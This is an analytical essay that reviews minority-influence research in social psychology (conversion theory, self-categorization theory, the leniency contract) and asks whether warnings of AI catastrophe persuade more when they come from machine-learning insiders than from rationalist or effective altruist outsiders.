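# In-group and out-group dissenters: minority influence research and warnings about AI catastrophe

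## Minority influence and the question raised by AI warnings

Minority influence occurs when a few dissenters change the judgements or attitudes of a majority. Social psychologists began to study it experimentally in the 1960s, after decades of research mostly on how groups put pressure on a lone member. In *Minority Influence*, Prislin (2022) counted 238 empirical studies published between 1960 and 2011 and another 33 by the end of 2020, with a peak in the 1990s. A minority that prevails may be wrong or harmful. Prislin's examples of ideas that began with a few people include both alarm about climate change and Nazism.

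Some research on minority influence examines whether it matters that the audience sees the dissenter as one of its own. The same question comes up in the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), where some people warn that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe as grave as human extinction. Some of them are researchers in machine learning (ML), the field that builds these systems. Others came to the subject through the rationalist and effective altruism movements, whose members many researchers regard as outsiders. People often assume that the researchers' warnings carry far more weight because they come from inside the field.

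### Two meanings of "minority"

The word "minority" can mean a faction that is few in number, or a social category, such as an ethnic group, that sets its members apart from most of the people around them. People often belong to one kind of minority but not the other. A surgeon who is the only person in her hospital to oppose a certain operation is in the numerical minority but fully belongs to the group of surgeons. A patient campaigner who opposes the same operation shares her view but is outside that group.

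An in-group is a group that the audience counts itself part of at the time, and an out-group is one that it does not. Alvaro and Crano (2017) point out in *Reflections on Gabriel Mugny's Contributions to Attitude-Centric Theory and Research* that early researchers used "minority" and "out-group" interchangeably. An experimenter who does this cannot tell whether an audience resisted a dissenter because few people shared the view or because the dissenter was an outsider. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, define a minority as lacking status and power as well as size. That definition fits a student who disagrees with her classmates better than a celebrated scientist who disagrees with his colleagues, because the scientist has few allies but plenty of status.

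### The blue-green experiments

In the 1950s the American psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will sometimes give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone else in the room has just given it. Serge Moscovici, a social psychologist in Paris, reversed the setup by having a minority of the group give the wrong answer.

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux published the first of these experiments in 1969. Groups of six people took a colour test, which confirmed that everyone had normal vision, and then looked at blue slides that differed only in brightness. They had to name each slide's colour and estimate its brightness. Two of the six were confederates, people working secretly for the experimenters, and in one version they called every slide green.

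The real participants then answered "green" 8.42% of the time, according to *Minority Influence*, a handbook chapter by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016). In a control group, where six participants answered privately and nobody tried to influence them, the figure was 0.25%. When the confederates said "green" on only two thirds of the slides, it was 1.25%, which did not differ reliably from the control group. Although the effect was small, Moscovici's team concluded that a minority without power or numbers gains influence through its behavioural style, above all through consistency.

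The researchers were more interested in a second result. Each participant afterwards went alone into what looked like an unrelated study and named the colours of disks ranging from blue to green. Those who had sat with the consistent minority started to say "green" earlier in the range than the control group. The shift was larger among those who had never agreed with the minority in front of the others.

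Moscovici and Lage (1976), in *Studies in social influence III*, compared the influence of minorities and majorities. Participants facing a consistent minority of two in a group of six gave green answers 10.07% of the time, compared with 0.75% for those facing an inconsistent minority and 1.22% for the control group. Participants facing a unanimous majority of confederates did so 40.16% of the time. But in a private colour test afterwards, only the people who had faced the consistent minority differed from the control group.

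### Conversion theory

In 1980 Moscovici set out conversion theory to explain this pattern. He argued that people who disagree with a majority compare themselves with others. They ask why they do not see what everybody else sees, and attend to what the others say rather than to the slide. They often go along in public while their own perception stays the same. When people disagree with a minority, they first assume that the minority is mistaken. If the minority keeps to its answer, seems confident and refuses to compromise, some of them begin to check the answer against the object itself, a process Moscovici called validation. They avoid agreeing openly because that would make them deviants too, but the effort to see what the minority sees changes their judgement later, when they are alone. Moscovici called this private change without public agreement conversion, and people may not be aware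 that it has happened.

Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, write that the conflict is more intense when the audience cannot easily attribute the dissenter's judgement to bad intentions or a personal defect. The dissenter's membership of a rival or unfamiliar group could well make that attribution easier, although the blue-green experiments did not test this.

Moscovici and Personnaz recognised that participants in the colour test might have picked up the habit of saying "green" without seeing anything differently, so they turned to afterimages. A person who stares at a colour and then at a white screen sees the complementary colour, which is yellow-orange after blue and red-purple after green. Participants who did not know this could not guess which answer would match the confederate's. The experimenters told 36 female students either that 81.8% of earlier participants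 had seen the slides as green or that 18.2% had, and then had a confederate call every slide green. Ten more students served as a control group.

Hardly anyone said "green" in either condition. But the afterimages reported by the 18 women in the minority condition moved towards red-purple, most clearly after the confederate had left the room, while those in the majority condition did not. Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established". Part of the movement may also be an ordinary drift back towards the average, because the minority group's afterimages were the furthest from red-purple before any influence began.

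Other laboratories did not confirm the finding in the form the theory needs. According to Butera and colleagues, Doms and Van Avermaet (1980) found the afterimage shift after both majority and minority influence, and Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980) found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Martin (1995) suggested that the original slide contained a good deal of green light, which people notice when an odd answer prompts them to look harder. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimages shifted in the opposite direction, whether a majority or a minority had given the odd answer.

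Conversion theory has done better at describing where minorities have their effect. A 1994 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Wood and colleagues found that minorities generally influence people more on private and indirect measures than on public ones. It did not support the theory's other claim, that majorities obtain only outward compliance.

Latane and Wolf deny that majorities and minorities exert influence through two different processes. They argue that the impact of any source of influence is a function of the product of its strength (status, power or ability), its immediacy (closeness in space or time) and the number of people involved. Each additional person adds less than the one before, and impact follows the curve *I = sN^t*, where *N* is the number of people, *s* is the impact of a single person and *t* is an exponent below one.

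Latane and Wolf cite a field experiment in which 1,008 people on an American campus signed forms about the quality of local newspapers. A single earlier signature persuaded 20% of those who would otherwise have taken the other side. The effect grew roughly as the cube root of the number of signatures, so eight would have a little over twice the effect of one. Bond (2005) later found that such curves fit the wider evidence no better than straight lines, except in studies of a very particular kind. If Latane and Wolf are still right about which factors determine influence, an eminent dissenter has more effect than an obscure one simply because of status, and group membership needs no special explanation.

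Mugny (1984) found a limit to minority influence. In a task like Asch's, he first found the usual pattern, in which the majority had open influence and the minority had hidden influence. He then told other participants that the task involved optical illusions and used a ruler to show them that lines that look different can be equal. In this version, the majority had both kinds of influence and the minority had neither. It seems that people who expect one side to be mistaken assume it is the minority. A warning about AI is a prediction, and one side will turn out to be wrong about it, so this result is less encouraging for people who issue such warnings than the blue-green experiments are.

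### Direct, indirect and delayed influence

Researchers now separate three kinds of change. Suppose that one parent at a school meeting argues that the school should ban phones.

- **Direct influence**, or focal change, is change on the very issue the dissenter argued about. Another parent comes to support the ban.
- **Indirect influence** is change on a related issue that the dissenter did not mention. The other parent still opposes the ban but decides that her children should not have screens in their bedrooms.
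- **Delayed influence** is change on the dissenter's issue that appears only some time after the message. The other parent votes against the ban that evening and supports it the following spring.

Whether an experimenter measures direct or indirect influence can determine the result. In a series of experiments that Mugny published in 1982, participants read texts by minority groups such as ecologists and antimilitarists. Some texts took an uncompromising tone and declared the group "absolutely" in favour of extreme positions, while others said it was "rather" in favour. Readers judged the two versions equally consistent, but the milder one generally had more direct influence. The two had about the same indirect influence.

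Pérez and Mugny (1987) were among the first to separate the in-group minority from the out-group minority, and their results also depend on the measure. They gave 165 Spanish girls aged 15 to 18 a strong argument for legal abortion, which most of the girls opposed. Some believed it came from a minority of women, their in-group, and others believed it came from a minority of men. Alvaro and Crano report that the in-group minority had no clear effect on attitudes to abortion. But the girls who read its message became more liberal about contraception, which the text never mentioned, and on that issue the in-group minority had more influence than the out-group minority. Measuring only attitudes to abortion would have missed this advantage. The experiment is limited because it had no majority source for comparison and used sex as the group boundary on a subject where women and men have different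 stakes.

### Who warns of AI catastrophe

Academic ML researchers are the clearest insiders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and both now warn that AI could escape human control. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the danger. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, rejects the warning.

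Some warnings about AI catastrophe come from people who work for the companies that build the most capable systems. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others have come from employees who resigned.

The rationalists are a community that formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and the website LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Here the worry about AI came before the movement. Yudkowsky helped found a research institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but then decided it would be dangerous by default. He wrote his essays on clear thinking partly to find people who could work on the problem.

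Effective altruism took shape around 2009 among philosophers at Oxford who wanted to know which charities do the most good, and its first concern was global poverty. Some members then reasoned that future people matter as much as people alive now, so preventing human extinction might do more good than anything else. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, persuaded many of them that AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

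The two movements share members, and both overlap with the field. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, founded a safety centre at Berkeley in 2016 with money from Open Philanthropy, a funder closely tied to effective altruism. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI from philosophy and the rationalist community, and resigned in 2024 with a public warning about the company. It is still useful to distinguish ML insiders from the outside safety community. Insiders trained and work in machine learning, and other researchers recognise them as colleagues. Members of the outside safety community came to AI risk through the two movements, though some people belong to both groups.

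### The claim that insiders persuade far more

The claim at issue is that a warning from an ML insider moves an audience much further than the same warning from the outside safety community. It combines several propositions, some of which could be false even if the rest are true.

Treating Hinton as an in-group dissenter and Yudkowsky as an out-group one assumes that the audience counts Hinton, an ML researcher, as one of its own. Another ML researcher probably does, but a legislator or voter may have no more in common with Hinton than with Yudkowsky. The comparison also assumes that shared membership explains any difference in their influence. The two also differ in training, honours and fame, and an audience that trusts experts would prefer Hinton without feeling any kinship with him.

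"Persuade" is ambiguous too. Self-categorization theory holds that people take the typical views of their own group as a guide to what is true, so it predicts change on the issue itself. William Crano's leniency contract is an unspoken bargain in which a group hears its own dissenters politely on the understanding that it will not change. It predicts a polite hearing and perhaps some movement on related questions. An ML researcher who listens respectfully to Bengio and then votes to fund more research on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) may have moved only in this second way.

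A dependable difference between two speakers can still be too small to justify the words "far more." Changing private opinions is also different from changing what institutions do. Many of the people who warn about AI want laws and limits on development, but Prislin argues that research on minority influence has largely set aside Moscovici's original question about social change and studied individuals' attitudes instead. She also reports that when groups must discuss an issue and reach a joint decision, members have often openly changed their position on the issue the minority raised. A legislative committee or company board may therefore respond to a dissenter quite differently from a student answering a questionnaire alone.

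## How shared group membership makes a dissenter credible

Self-categorization theory gives the most direct reason to expect ML researchers to heed a warning from a colleague more than the same warning from an outsider. The psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1980s from work on social identity, the part of people's sense of themselves that comes from the groups they belong to. According to the theory, a majority or a minority can influence people only if they see it as part of their own group.

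Turner was disputing Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's 1955 distinction between informational influence, in which people accept what others say as evidence, and normative influence, in which people go along with others to win approval or avoid disapproval. Spears (2021) points out in *Social Influence and Group Identity* that under this division a group can only put pressure on its members and cannot change what they really think. Turner replied that the agreement of one's own group is itself a kind of evidence, which people often accept privately as well as in public.

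### From shared membership to a changed opinion

Suppose a cyclist who opposes a mandatory helmet law hears another cyclist argue for one.

The listener first has to see the speaker as a fellow cyclist. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and according to Spears, which one comes to mind depends on how ready the person is to think in terms of that group and how well it fits the situation. Readiness depends above all on how strongly the person identifies with the group. Spears describes an experiment by Lea and colleagues (2007) in which each discussion group had a British man, a British woman, a Dutch man and a Dutch woman. Discussing whether British food is bad divided them by nationality, while discussing whether television should show more sport divided them by gender.

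Once the listener sees the speaker as another cyclist, she expects the two of them to agree about cycling. According to Barnum and Markovsky's *Group Membership and Social Influence* (2007), this expectation arises because people who think of themselves as members of a group start to see its members, themselves included, as interchangeable in the respects that define the group.

Two people who look at the same thing from the same position should reach the same view, so if a fellow group member disagrees with a listener, one of them has probably made a mistake, and it could be the listener. According to the theory, uncertainty comes from this kind of disagreement, and it grows with the distance between a person's opinion and those of her fellow members.

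She can resolve the uncertainty by trying to change the speaker's mind or by moving towards the speaker's view. She can also decide that the speaker is not a proper cyclist, which removes the need to agree. Shared membership therefore makes influence possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a group can always expel a dissenter or simply stop seeing them as a member.

If she does change her view, the theory predicts that she will move towards the group's prototype, the position that best represents cyclists in contrast to the people she is comparing them with. That position may not be close to what the speaker said.

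If the speaker were instead a motorist who has never owned a bicycle, the listener would not have expected to agree with him about cycling, so the disagreement would not surprise her. In Butera and colleagues' account of the theory, the difference in category is enough to explain the difference in opinion. She would therefore have no reason to doubt her own view. An ML researcher could likewise put Yudkowsky's pessimism down to his being a rationalist and think no more about it.

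### How the comparison group changes the prototype

Turner identified a group's prototype using the meta-contrast ratio, which is a person's average difference from the out-group divided by their average difference from fellow in-group members. The member with the highest ratio represents the group best, because that person is close to the other members and far from the outsiders.

Four hypothetical ML researchers rate their concern about AI catastrophe at 10, 20, 30 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The one at 50 is the dissenter. She differs from her colleagues by 40, 30 and 20 points, an average of 30. If the four compare themselves with outsiders at 90, she is 40 points from the out-group, and her ratio is 40 divided by 30, or about 1.3. If they compare themselves with people at 0, who see no danger, she is 50 points from the out-group, and her ratio is about 1.7.

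| Researcher's position | Average difference from the other three | Ratio when the out-group is at 90 | Ratio when the out-group is at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.3 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 30.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Nobody in this example changes their mind, but the dissenter goes from the least representative of the four to the second most representative. The researcher at 10 becomes less representative. When the outsiders are at 0, his ratio falls below one, which means his position is closer to theirs than to his own colleagues'.

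The prototype also shifts away from the out-group. The four researchers average 27.5, but their best representative is the one at 20 when the out-group is at 90, and the one at 30 when the out-group is at 0. This is how the theory explains group polarization, the tendency of a group to become more extreme after discussion. In *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990) used the theory to predict that a group facing a risk-taking out-group will shift towards caution, and that one facing a cautious out-group will shift towards risk. If the researchers have both out-groups in mind at once, everyone between 0 and 90 is 45 points from the out-groups on average. Only closeness to colleagues then matters, and the researchers at 20 and 30 tie as the best representatives.

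The dissenter's gain is modest. The theory predicts that her colleagues will gather around 30 when they have the unworried people in mind and around 20 when they have the very worried ones in mind, not that they will move to 50. If that holds outside the example, prominent warnings from the outside safety community could make a moderately worried researcher less persuasive among her colleagues, because she would start to look like one of the outsiders. The calculation does not predict how far anyone will move, and it is based only on people's opinions about one question, whereas colleagues may judge how typical someone is by her training or the papers she has written.

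Spears cites Barreto and Hogg's (2017) meta-analysis of 20 studies, which found that leaders who were more prototypical of their group had more influence in it. This is only indirect evidence about dissenters, because leaders often say what their group already accepts.

### Experiments on in-group and out-group sources

Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, tested the theory in three classic situations. The first used an optical illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who estimate the movement together usually drift towards a common figure. Confederates had less effect on this figure when the experimenters made it more obvious that the confederates and participants belonged to different categories.

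The second experiment adapted Asch's line task. *Abrams et al (1990)*, a teaching page about the study, describes four conditions. The participants were psychology students, who answered either in public or in private. The confederates, who gave wrong answers, were supposedly either also psychology students or students of ancient history. Study notes on the website Knowt give the sample size as 50, which would mean only about a dozen people in each condition.

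Participants conformed to the psychology students more in public than in private, but to the ancient historians more in private than in public. Abrams and colleagues concluded that being watched creates pressure to conform only when the watchers belong to one's own group. Participants also reported more uncertainty after facing in-group confederates than out-group ones, which is the step in the theory that most needs evidence.

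These results only partly fit the strict version of the theory. If the psychology students had really changed what the participants believed, all of their influence should have lasted in private. Some of it did not, so part of what looked like persuasion was a wish to fit in with fellow students. The participants also agreed with the ancient historians more readily in private, which suggests that they took the outsiders' answers as information but did not want to be seen agreeing with them. A legislator or researcher might likewise dismiss an outsider's warning in a meeting but still consider it afterward.

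In the third experiment, the opinions of two subgroups within a discussion group converged less when Abrams and colleagues emphasised the difference between the subgroups. But none of the three experiments was about a minority in the usual sense. The second used Asch's task, in which the confederates outnumber the participant, so it shows how group membership affects the power of a majority.

Barnum and Markovsky tested whether shared group membership has an effect when it carries almost no meaning. Their participants, all men, chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. A computer then told some of them that they and their partner both preferred Klee, told others that they preferred Klee and their partner Kandinsky, and gave the rest no information about groups. Next, each man judged which of two colours covered more area in each of 25 deliberately ambiguous patterns. For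 each pattern, he gave a first answer, saw his partner's, and gave a final one. The partner was fictitious, and the program made up the partner's answers so that they often differed from the participant's.

When the men disagreed with their partner, they switched to the partner's answer 43.9% of the time with an in-group partner (a fellow admirer of Klee), 36.7% with an out-group partner and 36.8% with a partner whose tastes they knew nothing about. The gap between in-group and out-group partners is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect that only just reached statistical significance. The men were also judging coloured shapes, a question nobody cared about beforehand.

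Sharing the participants' taste increased a partner's influence, but the out-group partner had no less influence than the unknown partner in the third condition, contrary to Barnum and Markovsky's prediction. Participants also rated the in-group partner as better at the task (55 on a scale of 100, against 46 for the out-group partner), so he may have had more influence simply because they assumed he was more competent. Barnum and Markovsky's theory treats group membership as a cue to competence.

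The study's sample is a weakness. Only 65 of the 98 men who took part remained in the analysis. Barnum and Markovsky removed 23 who said they paid little attention to their partner's choices or cared little about correct answers, but attention to the partner was also one of the outcomes they compared.

David and Turner (1996), in *Studies in Self-Categorization and Minority Conversion*, applied self-categorization theory to minority influence. They argued that lasting influence depends on perceived similarity, whereas Moscovici's conversion theory attributes minorities' influence to their difference from the audience. In each of their two studies, the message came from a majority or a minority of either the participants' own group or an out-group. The groups were real and mattered to the participants, and the attitudes measured were directly relevant to them. The first study measured attitudes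 immediately after the message and again after a delay. The second compared public answers with private ones.

Out-group sources failed to persuade participants in both studies, whether they spoke for a majority or a minority. Participants moved away from them, towards a more extreme version of their own group's position, and this shift persisted when they answered later or in private. In-group sources produced the pattern Moscovici had described. Majorities had more effect on immediate and public answers, while minorities had more effect on delayed and private ones. David and Turner note that this tended to be a difference of degree, so it would be wrong to conclude that in-group minorities have no immediate effect.

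This is the best evidence that delayed influence is specific to dissenters from inside the group. But as Butera and colleagues describe the design, the insiders and outsiders made different arguments, and the people hearing them already leaned towards the in-group's and against the out-group's. Participants may have resisted the out-group because they disliked what it said, in which case the speaker's membership explains less than it seems to. The claim about AI warnings is about the same warning coming from two kinds of speaker, which these studies did not test.

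The follow-up by David and Turner (1999) comes closer to isolating the effect of group membership, because the minority stayed the same and only its apparent membership changed. Feminist participants received a message from an extreme feminist minority. They changed their views later, but not immediately, mainly when the situation encouraged them to see the extreme feminists as fellow members. This pattern did not appear when the situation encouraged them to see the same women as a separate group.

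Two reviews give opposite accounts of how David and Turner arranged this. According to Butera and colleagues, the extreme feminists seemed like fellow members when participants compared feminists with other people, and like outsiders when they compared feminists with one another. Spears reports the reverse. The account by Butera and colleagues fits the meta-contrast ratio better, since a comparison with people who reject feminism makes the differences among feminists look small. The researcher at 50 benefited from the same shift when her colleagues compared themselves with people at 0.

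### Does the theory explain influence or restate it?

The most basic objection is that the theory is circular. If the only evidence that an audience sees a speaker as a member of its group is that the speaker persuaded it, then no result could disprove the claim that people follow their in-group.

The theory's flexibility makes this worry more serious. Spears stresses that people can define their group narrowly or broadly, even as the whole human species. He imagines someone alone in a foreign forest who sees a rabbit bolt and decides to run too, and suggests that the person and the rabbit might share an identity as tiger prey. It seems more natural to say that the person takes the running rabbit as evidence of a tiger. Spears offers the example to show how widely the theory applies, but it also shows how easily a defender can find a shared identity after the event.

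Defenders can answer that the theory makes predictions before anyone has been persuaded. An experimenter can assign people to groups, as Barnum and Markovsky did, or calculate the prototype from people's initial positions. Researchers can also test whether people who identify more strongly with the group conform more, which Spears calls the "litmus test" of whether group identity is at work. For example, White and colleagues (2009) found that a group's norms predicted recycling among people who identified strongly with it.

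The theory is testable, because the test can also go against it. Leander and colleagues (2020) found that threatening people's sense of personal control made them conform more to the prevailing norm, whether it was aggressive or helpful. How strongly they identified with the group made no difference, so Spears attributes the effect to a wish for approval. The test is still weaker than an experiment. People tend to join and identify with groups whose views they already share, so their agreement may have come before their identification.

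Spears also discusses a second circularity. If a group is part of the self, group influence looks like people influencing themselves. He replies that the information comes from other members, so listeners do learn something from outside themselves.

A harder problem is that the theory explains conformity better than dissent. If people become uncertain when they differ from their own group, a member who agrees with 99 colleagues and hears one disagree has little cause for doubt, because the 99 are in-group members too. The theory predicts that the lone dissenter will feel uncertain and move back towards everyone else. De Vries and colleagues (1996), whose work Butera and colleagues review, similarly argued that disagreement with a minority usually shakes people's confidence too little to make them examine the message. But they thought that the minority's consistency and in-group membership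 could make a difference.

The meta-contrast ratio gives a partial answer, since a dissenter can become more typical of the group when the comparison changes. David and Turner also hold that people pay attention to a minority from their own group, and that this attention leads to private or delayed change. Butera and colleagues find this account incomplete. It attributes majority and minority influence to the same process, perceived similarity, so it is unclear why attention should produce delayed change after a minority's message and immediate change after a majority's. Moscovici's theory has faults, but it does offer an explanation for this difference.

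Research in the same tradition also examines which group members are in a position to dissent. According to Dominic Packer's normative conflict model, members who identify strongly with a group sometimes reject its norms because they think those norms are harming it. Masson and Fritsche (2019) found that strongly identified members were especially likely to deviate in this way if they were also prototypical, and so secure in their position. Members on the edge of a group may conform more to prove their worth. This would fit the field of AI, where some of the most outspoken warnings come from people whose standing is secure, such as Hinton and Bengio, although their outspokenness could equally reflect their age, money or freedom from employers.

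Most experiments testing the theory's steps date from the 1990s or earlier. Spears acknowledges that research on the theory's foundations "has waned somewhat", although psychologists still apply its principles to topics such as online discussion, crowds and leadership. There is little evidence for the uncertainty step, and most of it is what participants told Abrams and colleagues about how they felt.

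### Outsiders who persuade

Some studies are evidence against the strict claim that only in-group sources can influence people. Butera and colleagues cite Martin (1988), in which out-group minorities were as influential as in-group ones, and Pérez and Mugny (1985), in which they were more influential.

Mugny and Pérez explained such results with dissociation theory, which holds that people who agree with a minority risk seeing themselves as the kind of person who belongs to it. If the minority has a bad reputation, the risk is greater when its members come from the listener's own group, because the listener already resembles them. People then focus on showing that they are different instead of considering the argument. An out-group minority is less threatening, so people can consider its argument without worrying that they belong to it. In an experiment by Mugny, Kaiser and Papastamou (1983),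 an in-group minority had more influence than an out-group one, but only when it had no negative associations.

Dissociation theory and Turner's theory make opposite predictions about how some audiences will respond to warnings about AI. An ML researcher may find it more embarrassing to side with a colleague the department considers a crank than to admit that a philosopher has a point.

The 1985 experiment that Butera and colleagues use to illustrate the outsider's advantage is shaky evidence, however. They report that the out-group minority had more influence in this experiment, which presented a message in favour of legal abortion at a Spanish girls' school. Alvaro and Crano report that the in-group minority had more influence in Pérez and Mugny's very similar 1987 experiment. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so this evidence doesn't strongly support either theory.

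Quiamzade and colleagues combine the theories by proposing that the advantage depends on how much agreeing with the minority threatens people's identity. The in-group minority has the advantage when the threat is small, as with David and Turner's feminists, and the out-group minority has it when the threat is greater, as with the Spanish schoolgirls. This is plausible, but it works only if researchers measure the threat before they see who was persuaded. Otherwise, they could adjust the level of threat to fit any result. It isn't obvious that siding with extreme feminists poses little threat to a moderate feminist, or less than supporting legal abortion posed to a Spanish schoolgirl.

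Defenders of self-categorization theory have two other replies. The first is that persuasive outsiders are the exception. Spears writes that literature reviews clearly suggest that minorities tend to have less influence when people explicitly class them as out-groups. The second is that a persuasive outsider may share a broader group with the audience. A rationalist and an ML researcher are outsiders to each other at a machine learning conference, but in an argument with an astrologer both might think of themselves as scientifically minded people. This reply is reasonable if the broader identity was prominent before the message. If defenders only mention it afterwards, they are again open to the charge of circularity.

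Spears's own scheme includes a kind of influence that does not depend on identity, in which people concentrate on the problem and the quality of the arguments without much concern for themselves or their groups. This position is considerably weaker than the claim that only in-group sources can persuade, and it leaves open when group membership matters most. An experiment by Lee (2008) on people communicating by computer gives some indication. Participants who could see one another responded to the strength of the arguments, while for those who were visually anonymous, argument quality mattered less than group norms.

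## Why groups hear out their own dissenters without agreeing

William Crano, a social psychologist at Claremont Graduate University in California, expects a group to give a dissenting member a polite hearing without agreeing with her. Under his theory, the leniency contract, her dissent first affects her colleagues' views on related questions that nobody was discussing. By contrast, if people take the views of their own group as a guide to what is true, a member who argues well should change her colleagues' minds about the issue she raises.

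### The steps of the leniency contract

Suppose a member of a walking club argues for banning dogs from its walks. Most members like having the dogs along, but they pay attention because they didn't expect a fellow member to object. Alvaro and Crano (1997), in *Indirect Minority Influence*, attribute the influence of in-group minorities to their distinctiveness, their unexpected position and the identity they share with their audience. But Sigall and colleagues (2006) describe an argument that people usually overlook minorities, and that repeating the same view helps a minority get noticed.

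The members now want to keep their opinion about dogs and hold the club together. Leniency lets them do both. They let the objector speak, argue little against her and do not disparage her, on the understanding that the dogs will stay. In a 2017 article, Alvaro and Crano write that all established groups have such a bargain. They call it unconscious in one passage and mutually recognised in another, and it is hard to see how it could be both.

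Alvaro and Crano think the missing counterarguments matter because people accept a claim first and need extra effort to reject it. They draw on a contrast the psychologist Daniel Gilbert made in 1991 between this view, which he attributed to Spinoza, and Descartes's view that people check whether a claim is true as they take it in. Club members who are being polite skip some of the effort of rejecting the objector's arguments, so those arguments stay in their minds largely unopposed.

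Alvaro and Crano describe a person's attitudes as a network in which thinking about one attitude activates others connected to it. The members have ruled out a change on dogs, so the pressure to change instead affects their view on a connected question, perhaps whether the club should walk through nature reserves in spring. They need not notice the connection. If their view on nature reserves changes enough, it becomes inconsistent with their view on dogs, and they may later change their minds about dogs too, to make the two views consistent.

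The bargain holds only while the dissent doesn't threaten the group's existence or core identity. A member who argues that walkers damage the countryside so badly that people should stay at home is attacking the purpose of the walking club. Under the theory, the other members have no reason to be lenient with her, and they will probably argue back.

The theory is also limited to people who already hold an opinion. Someone who has never thought about dogs on walks has no opinion to defend, and Alvaro and Crano write that the usual rules do not apply when people form an attitude for the first time.

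### Gay soldiers and gun control

The best-known evidence for the contract comes from Alvaro and Crano's 1997 paper. In a preliminary study of 408 people, they looked for links among a set of attitudes using multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique that places related attitudes close together on a map. Attitudes to gay people serving in the military were linked to attitudes to gun control, although the participants did not realise it.

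Students then read a message against letting gay people serve in the military, contrary to their own view. The experimenters attributed it either to an in-group minority of fellow students or to an out-group minority. Opinions about gay soldiers did not change, but the message from the in-group minority made students more opposed to gun control, which it had not mentioned. Jung and Bramson report in *A Recipe for Social Change* that a second study swapped the two issues and again found indirect influence.

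The effect depended on who wrote the argument, which it should not have if reading one conservative argument had simply brought other conservative ideas to mind. The swapped version also makes it unlikely that students are just easy to move on gun control. Students raised few counterarguments against the in-group message, as the theory requires.

The result is weaker evidence for the bargain itself, because a student who listens out of curiosity has not agreed to any bargain. Alvaro and Crano suggest curiosity as one possible motive for listening to fellow students, along with courtesy and a wish for group harmony.

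It is also unclear whether the message met the contract's condition. Alvaro and Crano reasoned that the issue was not central to the students' identity as members of a progressive university, but students proud of a progressive campus might find opposition to gay soldiers threatening. Researchers would need to measure the threat in advance, as they would to test Quiamzade and colleagues' proposal.

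Even if the theory is right, the dissenter may not get anything she wanted, since a student who campaigns against gay soldiers may have no interest in gun control.

### Delayed change on the original issue

The evidence for the last step comes from Crano and Chen (1998), who found, according to Alvaro and Crano, that people later changed their minds on the original issue if the indirect change had been large. Jung and Bramson add that this happened when the in-group minority's message was strong. A dissenter therefore still needs good arguments, even when leniency gets her a hearing.

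This association does not show that the shift on the related issue caused the later one. The people who moved furthest on the related issue may have been the most open to the message in general, but slower to admit agreeing with it. Cognitive rebalancing is the proposed process by which people bring the original attitude into line with the changed one, and Jung and Bramson describe it as still a conjecture.

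They used a computer simulation to find out whether this process could spread a rare opinion through a society. It consists of 1,600 simulated people on a grid, each with eight neighbours and two attitudes. One attitude is a colour, yellow or blue, and the other is a shape, circle or square. Yellow fits with circle, and blue fits with square. At the start, 1% of the people are yellow. In each round everyone compares one of their attitudes with that of a randomly chosen neighbour, and the simulation applies three rules:

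1. If the neighbour disagrees and has the local majority's view, the person adopts it.
2. If the neighbour disagrees and has a minority view, the person keeps the disputed attitude but changes the other one to fit the neighbour's view. This happens only if the neighbour's own two attitudes fit together.
3. Anyone whose two attitudes clash then picks one at random and changes it to fit the other.

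Under the first two rules alone, the yellow opinion died out. With the third rule, which represents rebalancing, yellow sometimes took over the whole population. This happened much less often when Jung and Bramson made rebalancing slightly less frequent.

The simulation shows that the mechanism could work, but it assumes the mechanism instead of testing it. The setup also favours the minority. Because the shapes start evenly split, almost half the people begin as blue circles, whose attitudes clash. In the first round, about half of these turn yellow through rebalancing, without any neighbour persuading them. As Jung and Bramson acknowledge, this adds about 24% of the population to the original 1% minority.

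### Conflict and validation as a rival explanation

In *The social psychology of minority influence* (1991), Gabriel Mugny and Juan Antonio Pérez explain indirect influence without appealing to leniency. They argue that people who disagree with a minority compare themselves with it and consider what agreeing would imply about them. These people may also try to work out the principle behind the minority's position, which is Mugny and Pérez's version of the process Moscovici called validation. Someone who opposes abortion may recognise that its supporters are asking for tolerance, and may then become more tolerant of contraception while still opposing abortion.

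A minority's influence depends on both activities. Mugny and Pérez use the term "identification conflict" for the discomfort of resembling the minority, which dissociation theory also describes. Their four predictions can be set out in a table.

| | Validation does not take place | Validation takes place |
|---|---|---|
| **Very strong identification conflict** | No influence | Indirect influence only |
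| **Moderate identification conflict** | Direct influence only | Direct and indirect influence |

Mugny and Pérez regard indirect influence without direct influence as the typical result for a minority. Crano's leniency contract predicts the same outcome for an in-group minority, but for a different reason. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, identifies three motives behind attitude change and resistance to it: concern with oneself, with other people and the rewards or punishments they can provide, and with a valid understanding of reality. Crano's explanation relies mostly on relations with other people, while Mugny and Pérez rely on the other two motives.

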